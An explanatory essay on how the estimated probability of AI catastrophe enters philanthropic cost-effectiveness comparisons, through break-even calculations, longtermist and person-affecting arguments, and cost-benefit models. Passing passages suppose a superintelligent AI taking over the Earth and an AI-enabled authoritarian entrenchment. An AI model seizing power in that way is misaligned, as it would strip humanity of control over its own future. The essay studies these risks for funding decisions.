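# How the Estimated Risk of AI Catastrophe Shapes Philanthropic Budgets Across Causes

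## How a probability of AI catastrophe becomes a cost per life saved

Cause prioritisation is the practice of dividing charitable money between different problems. A donor who has settled on malaria can compare bed nets with preventive medicine by counting deaths averted, but a donor who is also considering caged hens, pandemics and advanced AI has no such count. AI is the hardest of these to place because the catastrophe that most worries such donors, one that kills much or all of humanity, has never happened, so there is no death rate to look up. They therefore start from an estimated probability that AI causes a stated catastrophe within a stated period (the risk level, or p) and ask how much a small reduction in that probability would be worth.

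Four organisations do much of this reasoning in public. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a funder and adviser that works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It directed over $1 billion in 2025. GiveWell looks for the most cost-effective programmes in global health and directed $427 million to them in 2025. Longview advises large donors and runs funds on catastrophic risks, and it moved over $50 million in 2025. Rethink Priorities is a research group that builds models for comparing causes and, since May 2026, has run a fund that follows its own model.

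### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Comparisons between causes often begin with a framework of scale, neglectedness and solvability, which Coefficient Giving created. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, puts it into numbers in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale is how much better the world would be if the problem were solved. Cancer accounts for 8% of the world's ill health and malaria for 2.7%, so cancer is the bigger problem. Neglectedness depends on how much money and labour already goes into the problem. Global health receives about $300 billion a year, while factory farming receives under $100 million. Solvability is the share of the problem that would go away if people doubled that effort. Ageing shows why solvability matters. Almost two thirds of global ill health comes from ageing in some way and very few institutes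 work on its physical causes, but many scientists think the problem is so hard that extra money might achieve little.

The three numbers multiply to give good done per dollar. For a donor with a particular sum in hand it is easier to run neglectedness and solvability together into one figure, the share of the problem that a given amount of extra money removes. Call that figure tractability. Suppose a field spends $1 billion a year and a doubling would solve 0.1% of its problem. An extra $100 million is a tenth of a doubling, so it removes about 0.01%. (If returns fall off logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, the first extra $100 million removes nearer 0.014% and the tenth only 0.007%.)

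The estimated risk of AI catastrophe affects the problem's score for scale. 80,000 Hours scores problems so that two extra points mean ten times as much good. A problem gets 16 points for scale if solving it would cut extinction risk by 10%, 14 points for 1% and 12 points for 0.1%. Two people who put the AI risk at 10% and at 0.1% are therefore four points apart, the same gap as if they disagreed by a factor of 100 about how crowded the field is. The same table equates a 1% cut in extinction risk with saving a billion years of healthy life annually. 80,000 Hours calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain and says its own are somewhat out of date.

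Evaluating a cause this way is only a first pass. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, amarcusdavis points out that a cause can do well on every factor and still contain some projects that achieve a great deal and others that do harm. Funders make particular grants rather than funding "AI risk" as a whole, so the useful calculation is one for a particular grant.

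### The formula

For a grant that aims to prevent an AI catastrophe, the framework shrinks to one line:

good per dollar = p × share of the risk removed per dollar × loss if the catastrophe happens

Scale is the risk level times the loss, and tractability is the middle term. If the loss is measured in lives, inverting the result gives a cost per life saved.

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published a similar formula for biosecurity in 2017, using it to value a $250 billion programme against engineered and natural pathogens. As Thorstad (2023) explains in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, they divide the programme's cost by N × L × R, where N is the number of biological catastrophes expected in a century, L is the life-years lost in one of them, and R is the fraction by which the programme cuts N. They set R at 1% and L at 10^16 life-years, which is ten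 billion people living on Earth for a million years, so nearly all of the loss falls on people not yet born.

One of the three methods for estimating N gives a range of 1.6 to 80 catastrophes per million centuries. As N rises across that range, the cost per life-year falls from about $1,600 to $31. Because the rest of the calculation stays fixed, the fiftyfold uncertainty about the risk produces a fiftyfold uncertainty about the cost.

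### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a $100 million grant reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.01% of its initial level. The catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, and the donor counts only those lives. If the initial risk is 10%, the grant saves 0.10 × 0.0001 × 8.2 billion = 82,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of about $1,220 each.

| Risk level (p) | Fall in the probability of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
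|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 basis points | 82,000 | $1,220 |
| 2.44% | 0.024 basis points | 20,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 0.01 basis points | 8,200 | $12,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 basis points | 820 | $122,000 |

(A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point of probability.)

Those 82,000 lives are an average. The grant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe and saving everyone, and otherwise makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. 80,000 Hours also averages this way, scoring a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it, but concedes that people who dislike risk may not value the two equally.

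If a global health programme saves one life per $5,000, it would save 20,000 lives with $100 million. The AI grant would save 820,000 if the catastrophe were otherwise certain, so the two break even when p is about 2.4% (20,000 ÷ 820,000). The AI grant does more good per dollar than the global health programme only if p is higher than that.

The 2.4% owes everything to the invented tractability. Let the same grant remove 0.1% of the risk and break-even drops to 0.24%; let it remove 0.001% and break-even climbs to 24%. If the grant removes only 0.0001%, the formula asks for a risk level of 244%, which is to say that no probability of catastrophe, however high, would make it the better buy for this donor. A donor who argues about p without also having some view of what grants achieve is arguing about half of a product. (Real estimates of what grants achieve are scarce and vary a great deal.)

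The probability p and the estimated loss must also refer to the same catastrophe. Many published values of p are for existential catastrophe in the broad sense, which includes futures where humanity survives but permanently loses most of its prospects. Multiplying such a probability by 8.2 billion deaths counts deaths that would not occur in some of those futures.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when the quantities are linked. Thorstad objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate N and L separately and then multiply them, even though a riskier future holds fewer people to lose. With AI, the more likely link is between p and tractability, since a world where AI is very dangerous may well be one where the technical problem is hard and a grant achieves little. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that p is 19% and the $100 million removes 0.002% of the risk, or that p is 1% and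 the money removes 0.018%. The averages are 10% and 0.01%, as in the top row of the table, which gives a cost of $1,220 per life saved. Calculating the lives saved in each case and then averaging them gives a cost of about $4,360.

The break-even level also depends on the size of the grant, so a risk estimate that justifies some AI spending may not justify more. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, guessed that in fields like AI risk, beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much (Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*). If his ratio holds for the invented grant, $1 billion removes 0.02% of the risk. The first $100 million still breaks even at 2.4%, but the other $900 million removes only the same amount of risk again, so it breaks even at about 22%. On these numbers, a donor who puts the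 risk at 10% should give the first $100 million but not the other $900 million.

### Relative and absolute reductions

In the example, p works as a multiplier because the grant removes a fraction of the existing risk, which is a relative reduction. Thorstad illustrates that "a 20% reduction" can mean either a relative reduction, such as from 10% to 8%, or an absolute reduction of 20 percentage points, such as from 30% to 10%.

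When a cut in risk is absolute, its value does not depend on p, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known figure shows. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if the Earth can support 10^16 future lives, then cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The calculation is 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8, which does not include the current level of risk. Thorstad shows that the claim makes sense only if the cut is absolute. If the 10^-8 were instead a fraction of a 10% risk, the cut would be worth a tenth as much. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of another Thorstad paper, *High risk, low reward*, covers the relative case, in which halving a low risk produces only a small absolute reduction.

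Grantmakers who estimate effects directly in basis points are doing what Bostrom did. Suppose an evaluator reports that $100 million reduces AI risk by 0.1 basis points. In a population of 8.2 billion, that saves 82,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,220 each. The result is the same whether a donor puts the risk of catastrophe, p, at 10% or 1%, because p does not appear explicitly in the calculation.

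An estimate of how many basis points a grant takes off the risk of catastrophe already depends on p, the probability of catastrophe. A fall of 0.1 basis points is 0.01% of a 10% risk, 0.1% of a 1% risk and 1% of a 0.1% risk. A donor who puts p at 0.1% and accepts the evaluator's figure is therefore assuming that the grant removes a share of the risk 100 times larger than a donor who puts p at 10% has to assume, which few people would do knowingly. When a donor lowers p, the estimate in basis points should normally fall too, unless there is some reason to think the remaining risk is easier to remove. The opposite mistake is to multiply the 0.1 basis points by p again, which counts the risk twice and, when p is 10%, raises the cost per life saved from $1,220 to $12,200.

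### The global health benchmark

Thorstad takes the $5,000 figure from GiveWell's 2021 work, and it is still fairly close to GiveWell's more recent estimates. GiveWell (2021), on a page last updated in November 2025, estimates that its grants from 2022 to 2024 cost an average of $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for malaria nets. Replacing $5,000 with these figures in the worked example gives break-even risk levels from about 3.5% for vitamin A down to 2.2% for nets.

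These figures are averages, but a donor deciding where to send the next dollar needs the marginal cost. Within the malaria medicine programme alone, one grant in Borno, Nigeria, cost about $3,500 per life saved, while GiveWell estimated about $9,500 for another in South Sudan. GiveWell illustrates the difference between average and marginal cost with a made-up example: the first $1 million of nets goes to the areas with the worst malaria and saves lives at $5,000 each, and the next $2 million goes to milder areas and saves them at $8,000 each. A donor who gives after the first $1 million therefore pays $8,000 per life. The hypothetical AI grant would match that cost at a risk level of only 1.5%.

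GiveWell funds programmes that do at least a set multiple of the good done by giving the same money as cash to people in poverty. In 2026 it lowered that multiple from 8 to 6 because it expected more money, most of it from Coefficient Giving (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). In July, Coefficient Giving raised an earlier commitment of $175 million to $1 billion, halved the standard for its own global health grants to one year of healthy life per $100, and warned that GiveWell's marginal cost-effectiveness would fall (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). A grant that only just qualifies at a multiple of 6 costs a third more per unit of good than one that only just qualified at 8. The break-even risk level against such a grant therefore falls by a quarter, even if nobody's view of AI changes.

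Counting years of life instead of lives has the opposite effect. Malaria kills mostly young children, who have more life ahead of them than the average person an AI catastrophe would kill. To illustrate with round numbers, if a child saved from malaria gains 60 years and the average catastrophe victim would lose 40, the original 2.4% becomes about 3.7%.

GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures extremely rough and asks readers not to take them literally. That warning is fair, but the choices just described shift the break-even level only between roughly 1% and 4%. Serious estimates of p vary much more widely than that, as do estimates of tractability, so the benchmark is clearly the least uncertain number in the comparison.

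### Five ways to use the number

Donors can agree on every line of this arithmetic and still end up with very different budgets. Some count future generations in the loss, which makes it so large that even a small p may be enough to favour AI. Others count only people alive now or soon, so an AI grant has to compete with malaria nets at roughly the prices above. Karnofsky's approach was to give each plausible worldview (a bundle of moral and empirical assumptions that ranks causes) significant resources of its own, so that the whole budget doesn't depend on a single estimate of p. Rethink Priorities prefers to compare all the causes in one model, with the moral assumptions and the uncertainty about AI as inputs that anyone can change. Some donors would give the risk level little weight because they doubt that anyone knows p well enough to justify moving hundreds of millions of dollars.

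## The case that future generations decide the comparison

The break-even risk level of 2.4% in the worked example counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive. Longtermists, who think effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, object that extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Suppose that a surviving humanity would go on to have 10^14 (a hundred trillion) more people, and that their lives count as much as anyone's. The same $100 million grant, removing the same 0.01% of the risk, then breaks even with global health at a risk level of 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000. A donor unsure whether the risk is 1% or 10% would then rank the grant above global health at either estimate, since both are far above the break-even level.

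### Astronomical stakes

Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in 2003, as Greaves and MacAskill (2021) acknowledge in *The case for strong longtermism*. He started from total utilitarianism, which values a world by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Galaxies last for billions of years and could support enormous populations. Settling them a few decades late would lose very little of the potential welfare, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth delaying settlement by more than 10 million years.

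Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that impact on the far future (from about a century out) is the most important feature of what people do today. Their case needs only one option whose expected far-future benefit clearly exceeds the best near-future benefit that money can buy. Their near-future benchmark is malaria nets at $4,000 per life, or 0.025 lives per $100. The obvious worry about far-future benefits is that the effects of any action fade over the centuries. Extinction is their best example of an effect that doesn't fade, because humanity would not evolve again.

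"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses three estimates of the number of future lives because such estimates vary widely. The restricted estimate, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for 10,000 centuries with ten billion lives in each, and gives no chance to space settlement or conscious software. A one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system is enough to produce the low estimate, 10^18. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable figure is at least 10^24, their main estimate, because even a slim chance of settling the galaxy adds enough lives to dominate the probability-weighted average.

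| Lives saved or added per $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The AI row rests on two judgements, which Greaves and MacAskill admit have no hard quantitative evidence to support them. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, which they consider highly conservative compared with expert estimates of 1–10%. They also suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent such a catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

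Even in the last column, where the AI risk is 0.1%, AI work beats nets by a factor of 4,000. At a risk of 0.01% the factor would still be 400, and the two would be equal at a risk of about 1 in 4 million. Asteroid and pandemic work are both worse than nets in that column, so the claim that future generations decide the comparison is much more robust for AI than for the other two.

However, a tenfold error in p is harmless only when the rival cause does little for the far future. Biosecurity also protects future generations, so the size of the future cancels out when it is compared with AI, and a tenfold error in p changes the result tenfold. In the table, AI beats pandemic work by a factor of 5,000. A factor of about 22 comes from the assumed risks (0.1% for AI, about 1 in 22,000 for an extinction-level pandemic). The remaining factor of 250 comes from assuming that removing 1% of the risk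 costs $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics. The pandemic figure is the cost of strengthening health systems in general, while the AI figure is a guess about well-chosen grants, so that part of the gap is very weak evidence about which cause is better.

### If the risk never falls

Every number in the table multiplies a cut in this century's risk by a fixed number of future lives. Toby Ord, a philosopher who puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, called this way of calculating the trivial model. He worked out a replacement in unpublished notes, which Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, extended. (The same paper also appears as Adamczewski (2017), so later writers speak of Ord and Adamczewski.)

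The trouble with a fixed number of future lives is that surviving this century only gets humanity as far as the next one, which may be just as dangerous. In the simplest version of the replacement, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and a grant removes a share f of this century's risk without affecting later ones. The value of the grant then takes three steps:

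1. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, a gain of fr.
2. Surviving this century is worth v now, plus v(1 − r) for the next century, plus v(1 − r)² for the one after that, and so on. The series adds up to v/r.
3. The grant is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

The risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human existence. When r is high, the grant adds more to the chance of survival, but survival is worth less because a catastrophe will probably happen in a later century anyway. According to Sittler, Ord concluded that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes."

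Ord worked with shares of the risk because he expected the last percentage points to be the hardest to remove. If a grant instead lowers the probability by a fixed amount d, the second and third steps give a value of d × v/r, so a higher risk makes the grant worth less. Thorstad (2023) points out in *High risk, low reward* that the same absolute cut is a hundred times more valuable when the risk is 0.2% per century than when it is 20%. He calls the belief in a high risk "existential risk pessimism" and argues mainly that it undermines the astronomical value that pessimists tend to see in reducing the risk.

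A donor who assumes a 20% risk of extinction in every century can't also expect 10^14 future lives. At ten billion lives per century, that many lives would take 10,000 centuries, and humanity would last that long on average only if the risk were about 0.01% per century. With a 20% risk, humanity would last four more centuries on average, which allows for about 40 billion more lives.

Even if this argument is right, AI grants can still save more lives per dollar than malaria nets. Suppose again that a century contains ten billion lives, and that AI is the only source of extinction risk. The $100 million grant that removes 0.01% of this century's risk is then worth a million lives, at $100 each, against $5,000 for global health. The cost per life is $100 at every risk level, so there is no longer a break-even value of p. The comparison depends instead on tractability, and nets are the better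 use of the money only if the $100 million removes less than 0.0002% of the risk. Given his assumptions, Thorstad has refuted the claim that the stakes are astronomical, but the benefit can still be large enough to beat the alternatives if grants achieve enough.

In reality AI is one of several extinction risks, so the value of the grant does depend on p, though less than proportionally. Removing a share of the AI risk removes a smaller share of the total risk r, so the grant's value is proportional to p/r, the fraction of all extinction risk that comes from AI. If a donor puts the other risks at 1% per century and raises the AI risk from 1% to 10% per century, AI's fraction of the total rises from 50% to about 91%. This tenfold increase in the estimated AI risk makes the AI grant only about 1.8 times as valuable.

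Later centuries may be worth more than this one because more people may live in them and live better. Thorstad models this by letting a century's value grow in proportion to its number, counting from the present century (linear growth), or to the square or cube of that number. The table gives the value of removing 10% of this century's risk, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
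|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth can make the stakes astronomical, but mainly for optimists about risk. The faster the growth, the more a pessimistic r reduces the stakes. A civilisation spreading through space in all directions would achieve cubic growth, but Thorstad doubts that this expansion would start soon enough to help, given that demographers expect the human population to shrink.

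Lasting reductions in risk don't solve the pessimist's problem either. If every century has the same value and a 20% risk, an action that cut the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century. Cutting it by 90% forever would be worth 45 centuries, which is a lot but far less than Greaves and MacAskill have in mind.

### If the danger passes

Many people who think the current risk is high also think it is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to control them. Under this hypothesis, if humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

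Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries with a risk of r in each. A grant that removes a share f of this century's risk still adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity must then get through the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which has a probability of (1 − r)^(N−1). The long-run gain is therefore

f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × value of the safe future

plus a smaller amount, never more than fv, for the dangerous centuries themselves. Raising r increases the first r in the formula, since there is more risk for the grant to remove, and reduces (1 − r)^(N−1), since humanity is less likely to survive what follows. The product is largest when r = 1/N.

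| Dangerous centuries (N) | Risk with the largest gain | Effect of raising r from 2% to 20% | Effect of raising r from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 times larger | 4 times larger |
| 2 | 50% | 8.2 times larger | no change |
| 5 | 20% | 4.4 times larger | 64 times smaller |
| 10 | 10% | 1.6 times larger | about 65,500 times smaller |
| 20 | 5% | 4.7 times smaller | about 69 billion times smaller |

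Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day this year. The first person should try hard to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do and may as well enjoy themselves.

The value of reducing risk this century depends on how far the risk later falls and how soon. If the risk is 20% per century for five centuries and then falls to 0.01%, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth about 82 centuries. If the risk falls only to 1%, the same reduction is worth 0.9 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the reduction is worth 0.1 centuries in both cases, the same as if the risk never fell.

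All the changes in the table come from raising r in every dangerous century at once. If a donor instead raises only this century's risk from 2% to 20% and leaves the next four at 2%, the gain grows tenfold, exactly as it would if there were only one dangerous century. So a donor who revises p upward also needs to decide how much to change the estimates for later centuries. Evidence that AI systems due in the next decade are hard to control may have little bearing on the risk in 2300, whereas evidence that humanity handles every powerful technology recklessly is highly relevant to it.

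Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a lasting fall in risk and finds none convincing. The first is that humanity may grow wiser, for instance by acting as one instead of as competing nations. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so unification would give their governments at most about seven times as many people to protect, far less than the hypothesis needs. The second is that richer societies may spend more on safety, as the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued using a growth model. But his model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. The third is that humanity may settle other planets. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 per century, and a colony on Mars would do little to stop a superintelligent machine that had taken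 over the Earth.

Sittler identifies an underlying disagreement about where the risk comes from. If a few causes such as war and pandemics account for nearly all of it, then humanity will very probably have dealt with them if it survives for a thousand centuries, and its risk from then on will be low. If the risk comes from new inventions that never stop appearing, surviving the earlier ones is little reassurance about the next. Even a finite number of inventions could make survival unlikely, since the chance of surviving 500 that each carry a 1% risk is below 1%.

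Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, argued that nobody knows enough to put the chance of surviving a billion years below 1%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* uses his point against Thorstad. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, made the related complaint that even a constant risk of 0.01% per century, which Thorstad treats as low, leaves practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. Sittler answers that surviving a billion years means surviving ten million separate centuries, so giving it a tiny probability no longer seems so overconfident.

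A longtermist can concede that the time of perils hypothesis is unlikely to be true. Suppose a donor gives it a 1% chance. If it is true, the risk is 20% per century for five centuries and then falls to one in a million per century. If it is false, the risk stays at 20% per century forever. Removing 10% of this century's risk is worth about 8,200 centuries in the first case and 0.1 in the second, for a weighted average of about 82. Nearly all of that value comes from a hypothesis the donor thinks is probably false, and some donors refuse on principle to let small chances of enormous payoffs determine their budgets. Still, this seems the best reply to Thorstad, since it doesn't require confidence about how the danger ends.

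### Testing other combinations

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a 2023 report by Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities, extended the calculation beyond a constant risk and a single drop to any sequence of yearly risks and yearly values. It also allowed the effect of an action to last for any number of years, because a law that restricts AI computing power, for example, might survive only until the next election. One of the report's four risk patterns adds a second dangerous period after the first (two "great filters"), and another has the risk decay gradually. Combining the four risk patterns with five patterns of value gives twenty futures.

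His unit is one year of the world as it was in 2023, roughly 8 billion people at 0.85 years of healthy life each. If risk and value stay constant, an action that removes 0.01% of the existing extinction risk for five years is worth 0.0005 of such a year, or about 3.4 million years of healthy life. At Coefficient Giving's current standard of $100 per healthy year, a donor should be willing to pay $340 million for it. If the risk is high now and falls later, the action is worth about 18 times as much, or $6 billion. If the value of the future also grows cubically, the action is worth 54,600 years of the present world, which at the same $100 rate is far more than the world economy.

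Assumptions about growth alone therefore change the answer by a factor of about six million when the danger passes. Beside that, a tenfold disagreement about p is small. Adding a second dangerous period, which sounds like a serious objection to the time of perils, lowers the value by only about a fifth. (That result depends on his default settings, with a second period no longer than a few human lifetimes.)

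The comparison also depends heavily on how long an action's effect lasts. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, partly because politics and technology change and partly because someone else might have done the same thing a few years later. A donor who brings a safety measure forward by five years should take credit only for the risk it reduces in those five years.

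Muñoz Morán also proves that, for all the patterns of value he considers, the expected value of the future is finite as long as the long-run risk settles at some level above zero. A comment thread titled *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* describes a way around the proof. If a donor is unsure what the long-run risk is, and the possible levels include some arbitrarily close to zero, the expected value across those levels can be infinite even though it is finite at each one. A model with one fixed long-run risk leaves out this uncertainty, which matters most to a longtermist.

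Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces the report's research series, says the value is astronomical under only "a select few assumptions". That is a fair summary if the twenty futures are counted one by one. But a longtermist who averages across them will still get an enormous value, because the cubic case outweighs all the others unless its probability is very small. The dispute is then about how to average, which more modelling of the separate cases won't settle.

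### What AI would have to do

Most of the arguments that Thorstad rejects have little to do with AI. In a footnote, he mentions that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He leaves the question open because it needs more space than a paper allows. This version of the hypothesis is the one that matters to a donor to AI safety, and several conditions must hold for it to be true.

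The danger from AI would have to be mostly a one-time event. Once people had built a highly capable system that did what they wanted, later systems would have to be safe too, perhaps because the early ones helped to build and police them. If every generation of AI carries its own risk, AI is another endless supply of inventions and the constant-risk result applies.

AI would also have to reduce the other risks, because surviving AI is worth much less if an engineered pandemic follows fifty years later. *Causes and uncertainty* similarly argues that work on AI alignment loses much of its value if a nuclear war is coming soon anyway, and gains a great deal if well-aligned AI would make such a war less likely. The risks would also have to fall soon, fall very far and stay low for an extremely long time. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines a similar chain of assumptions, and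 the model behind the organisation's Cross-Cause Fund also assumes a time of perils.

These conditions support each other to some extent, because an AI system powerful enough to prevent pandemics and wars is probably also powerful enough to prevent the construction of dangerous rivals. Giving each condition a separate 10% probability and multiplying would therefore underestimate the chance that all of them hold. But most of the conditions require a person or machine to hold a great deal of power for a very long time, and such a future might not be good even if it were safe.

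### Surviving and doing well

Greaves and MacAskill described this problem in 2021. In what they call an entrenchment scenario, an authoritarian country develops superintelligent AI first, uses it to dominate the world and hands power to a system that has the same goals as its leader. Because the system can copy itself and never dies, those goals could last as long as civilisation does. Even if humanity survived and its population became vast, the future could still be far worse than it might have been.

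In 2025 MacAskill and the research organisation Forethought went further and argued that improving the future may matter as much as survival. This idea fits the earlier models. Sittler, for example, writes the value of the future as a sum over time of the chance of surviving to each point, multiplied by the number of beings alive then and how good their lives are. Extinction risk affects only the chance of survival.

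A donor can use p, the estimated risk of extinction, to compare preventing extinction with improving the futures that follow survival. Suppose p is 10% and those futures will on average be half as good as they could be. Removing the whole risk would add 0.10 × 0.5, or 5% of the best possible future. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.90 × 0.5, or 45%, which is nine times as much. If the donor lowers p to 1%, the two gains become 0.5% and 49.5%, a ratio of 99 to 1. Preventing extinction is the larger problem only when p is greater than the average shortfall in the quality of surviving futures. For extinction to be the larger problem at a p of 10%, the donor would have to expect those futures to reach more than 90% of their potential on average.

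So a low p, usually a reason to move money away from AI, can also be a reason to move it towards AI work that affects who controls these systems and what they aim for. But an improvement counts here only if it lasts, and it is easier to see why extinction is permanent than why better values or institutions would be. Muñoz Morán left efforts to improve the future's value to later research, so his twenty futures include no estimate of what those efforts are worth.

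Donors who add the value of improving the future to their calculations also have to check which outcomes their p already covers. An estimate of existential catastrophe in the broad sense includes the worst entrenched futures, so a donor who uses it and then adds the full value of improving the future counts those futures twice. An estimate of extinction alone avoids this problem because it excludes all entrenched futures.

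## The case for counting only those alive now or soon

Many people don't believe that anyone loses out by never coming into existence. On their view, extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed, but not for the generations who would have followed. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view because it judges outcomes by how they affect particular people. Other donors would count future people but don't trust forecasts of how many there will be. Both groups limit the losses they count, and if they count only people alive today, the limit is 8.2 billion lives.

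The ceiling makes p, the estimated risk, far more important, because the AI grant in the worked example beats malaria nets only if p is above about 2.4%. Several authors still argue that the narrower view justifies much more spending on AI safety than there is now.

### A government's cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley set longtermism aside for a political reason. A government that took it seriously would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would soon vote that government out. Shulman and Thornley prefer the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules.

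The test depends on the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 17%, or about 1.85% per decade.
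2. A ten-year programme of biosecurity, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety work would cost less than $400 billion and lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. A global catastrophe, as Shulman and Thornley define it, kills at least 5 billion people out of at most 9 billion. Cutting its probability by 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $11.8 million, with a range from $7 million to $16.5 million. At $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
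5. If the government pays the whole cost at the start and the whole benefit arrives ten years later, a discount rate of 7% a year shrinks the benefit to $646 billion.

The benefit is 1.6 times the cost, so the programme passes. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the reduction, which raises the ratio above 5. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio is over 20.

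The weak point is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1 points with a thought experiment in which the programme prevents a catastrophe in at least one out of every 1,000 worlds like ours. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is. But the 0.5 points is over a quarter of all the risk they start from, and about 94% of the itemised cost goes to biosecurity. Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics is only about 0.3 points per decade, so even a programme that eliminated this risk would need another 0.2 points from the $20 billion or so set aside for AI and nuclear work. (Shulman and Thornley reply in advance that Ord's 3% covers only existential catastrophes, and that the chance of a pandemic killing billions is higher.)

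Because they state the reduction in percentage points, p doesn't appear in their final sum. Holding fixed the share of the risk that the programme removes shows how the ratio of benefit to cost falls with p:

| Assumptions | Ord's risks | AI risk a tenth as large | All three risks a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount | 8 | 4 | 0.8 |
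| 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life, 3% discount | 20 | 10 | 2 |

(The middle column assumes that the programme removes the same share of each risk.)

If all three risks were a tenth as large, the programme would therefore fail the test on all but the most generous assumptions. AI work does better when assessed alone, because Shulman and Thornley budget only $10 billion for it. On their most cautious values, that spending is justified if it removes 0.15% of the decade's AI risk. If the AI risk were a tenth as large, it would have to remove 1.5%. That still seems achievable, since the budget is a hundred times what they say the world spends on the problem in a year.

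Counting only the living also changes which catastrophes matter most. Ord thinks full-scale nuclear war is fifty times as likely as a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A longtermist who accepts his estimates puts the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. But if only present lives count, a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people is nearly a third as bad as a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8.2 billion. A donor who counts this way should therefore take nuclear war much more seriously than the longtermist does. Such a donor also has little reason to fund refuges in which a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation.

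### How much of an economy to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts believe AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head.

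In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. They should keep moving money to safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if they spent it on themselves. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

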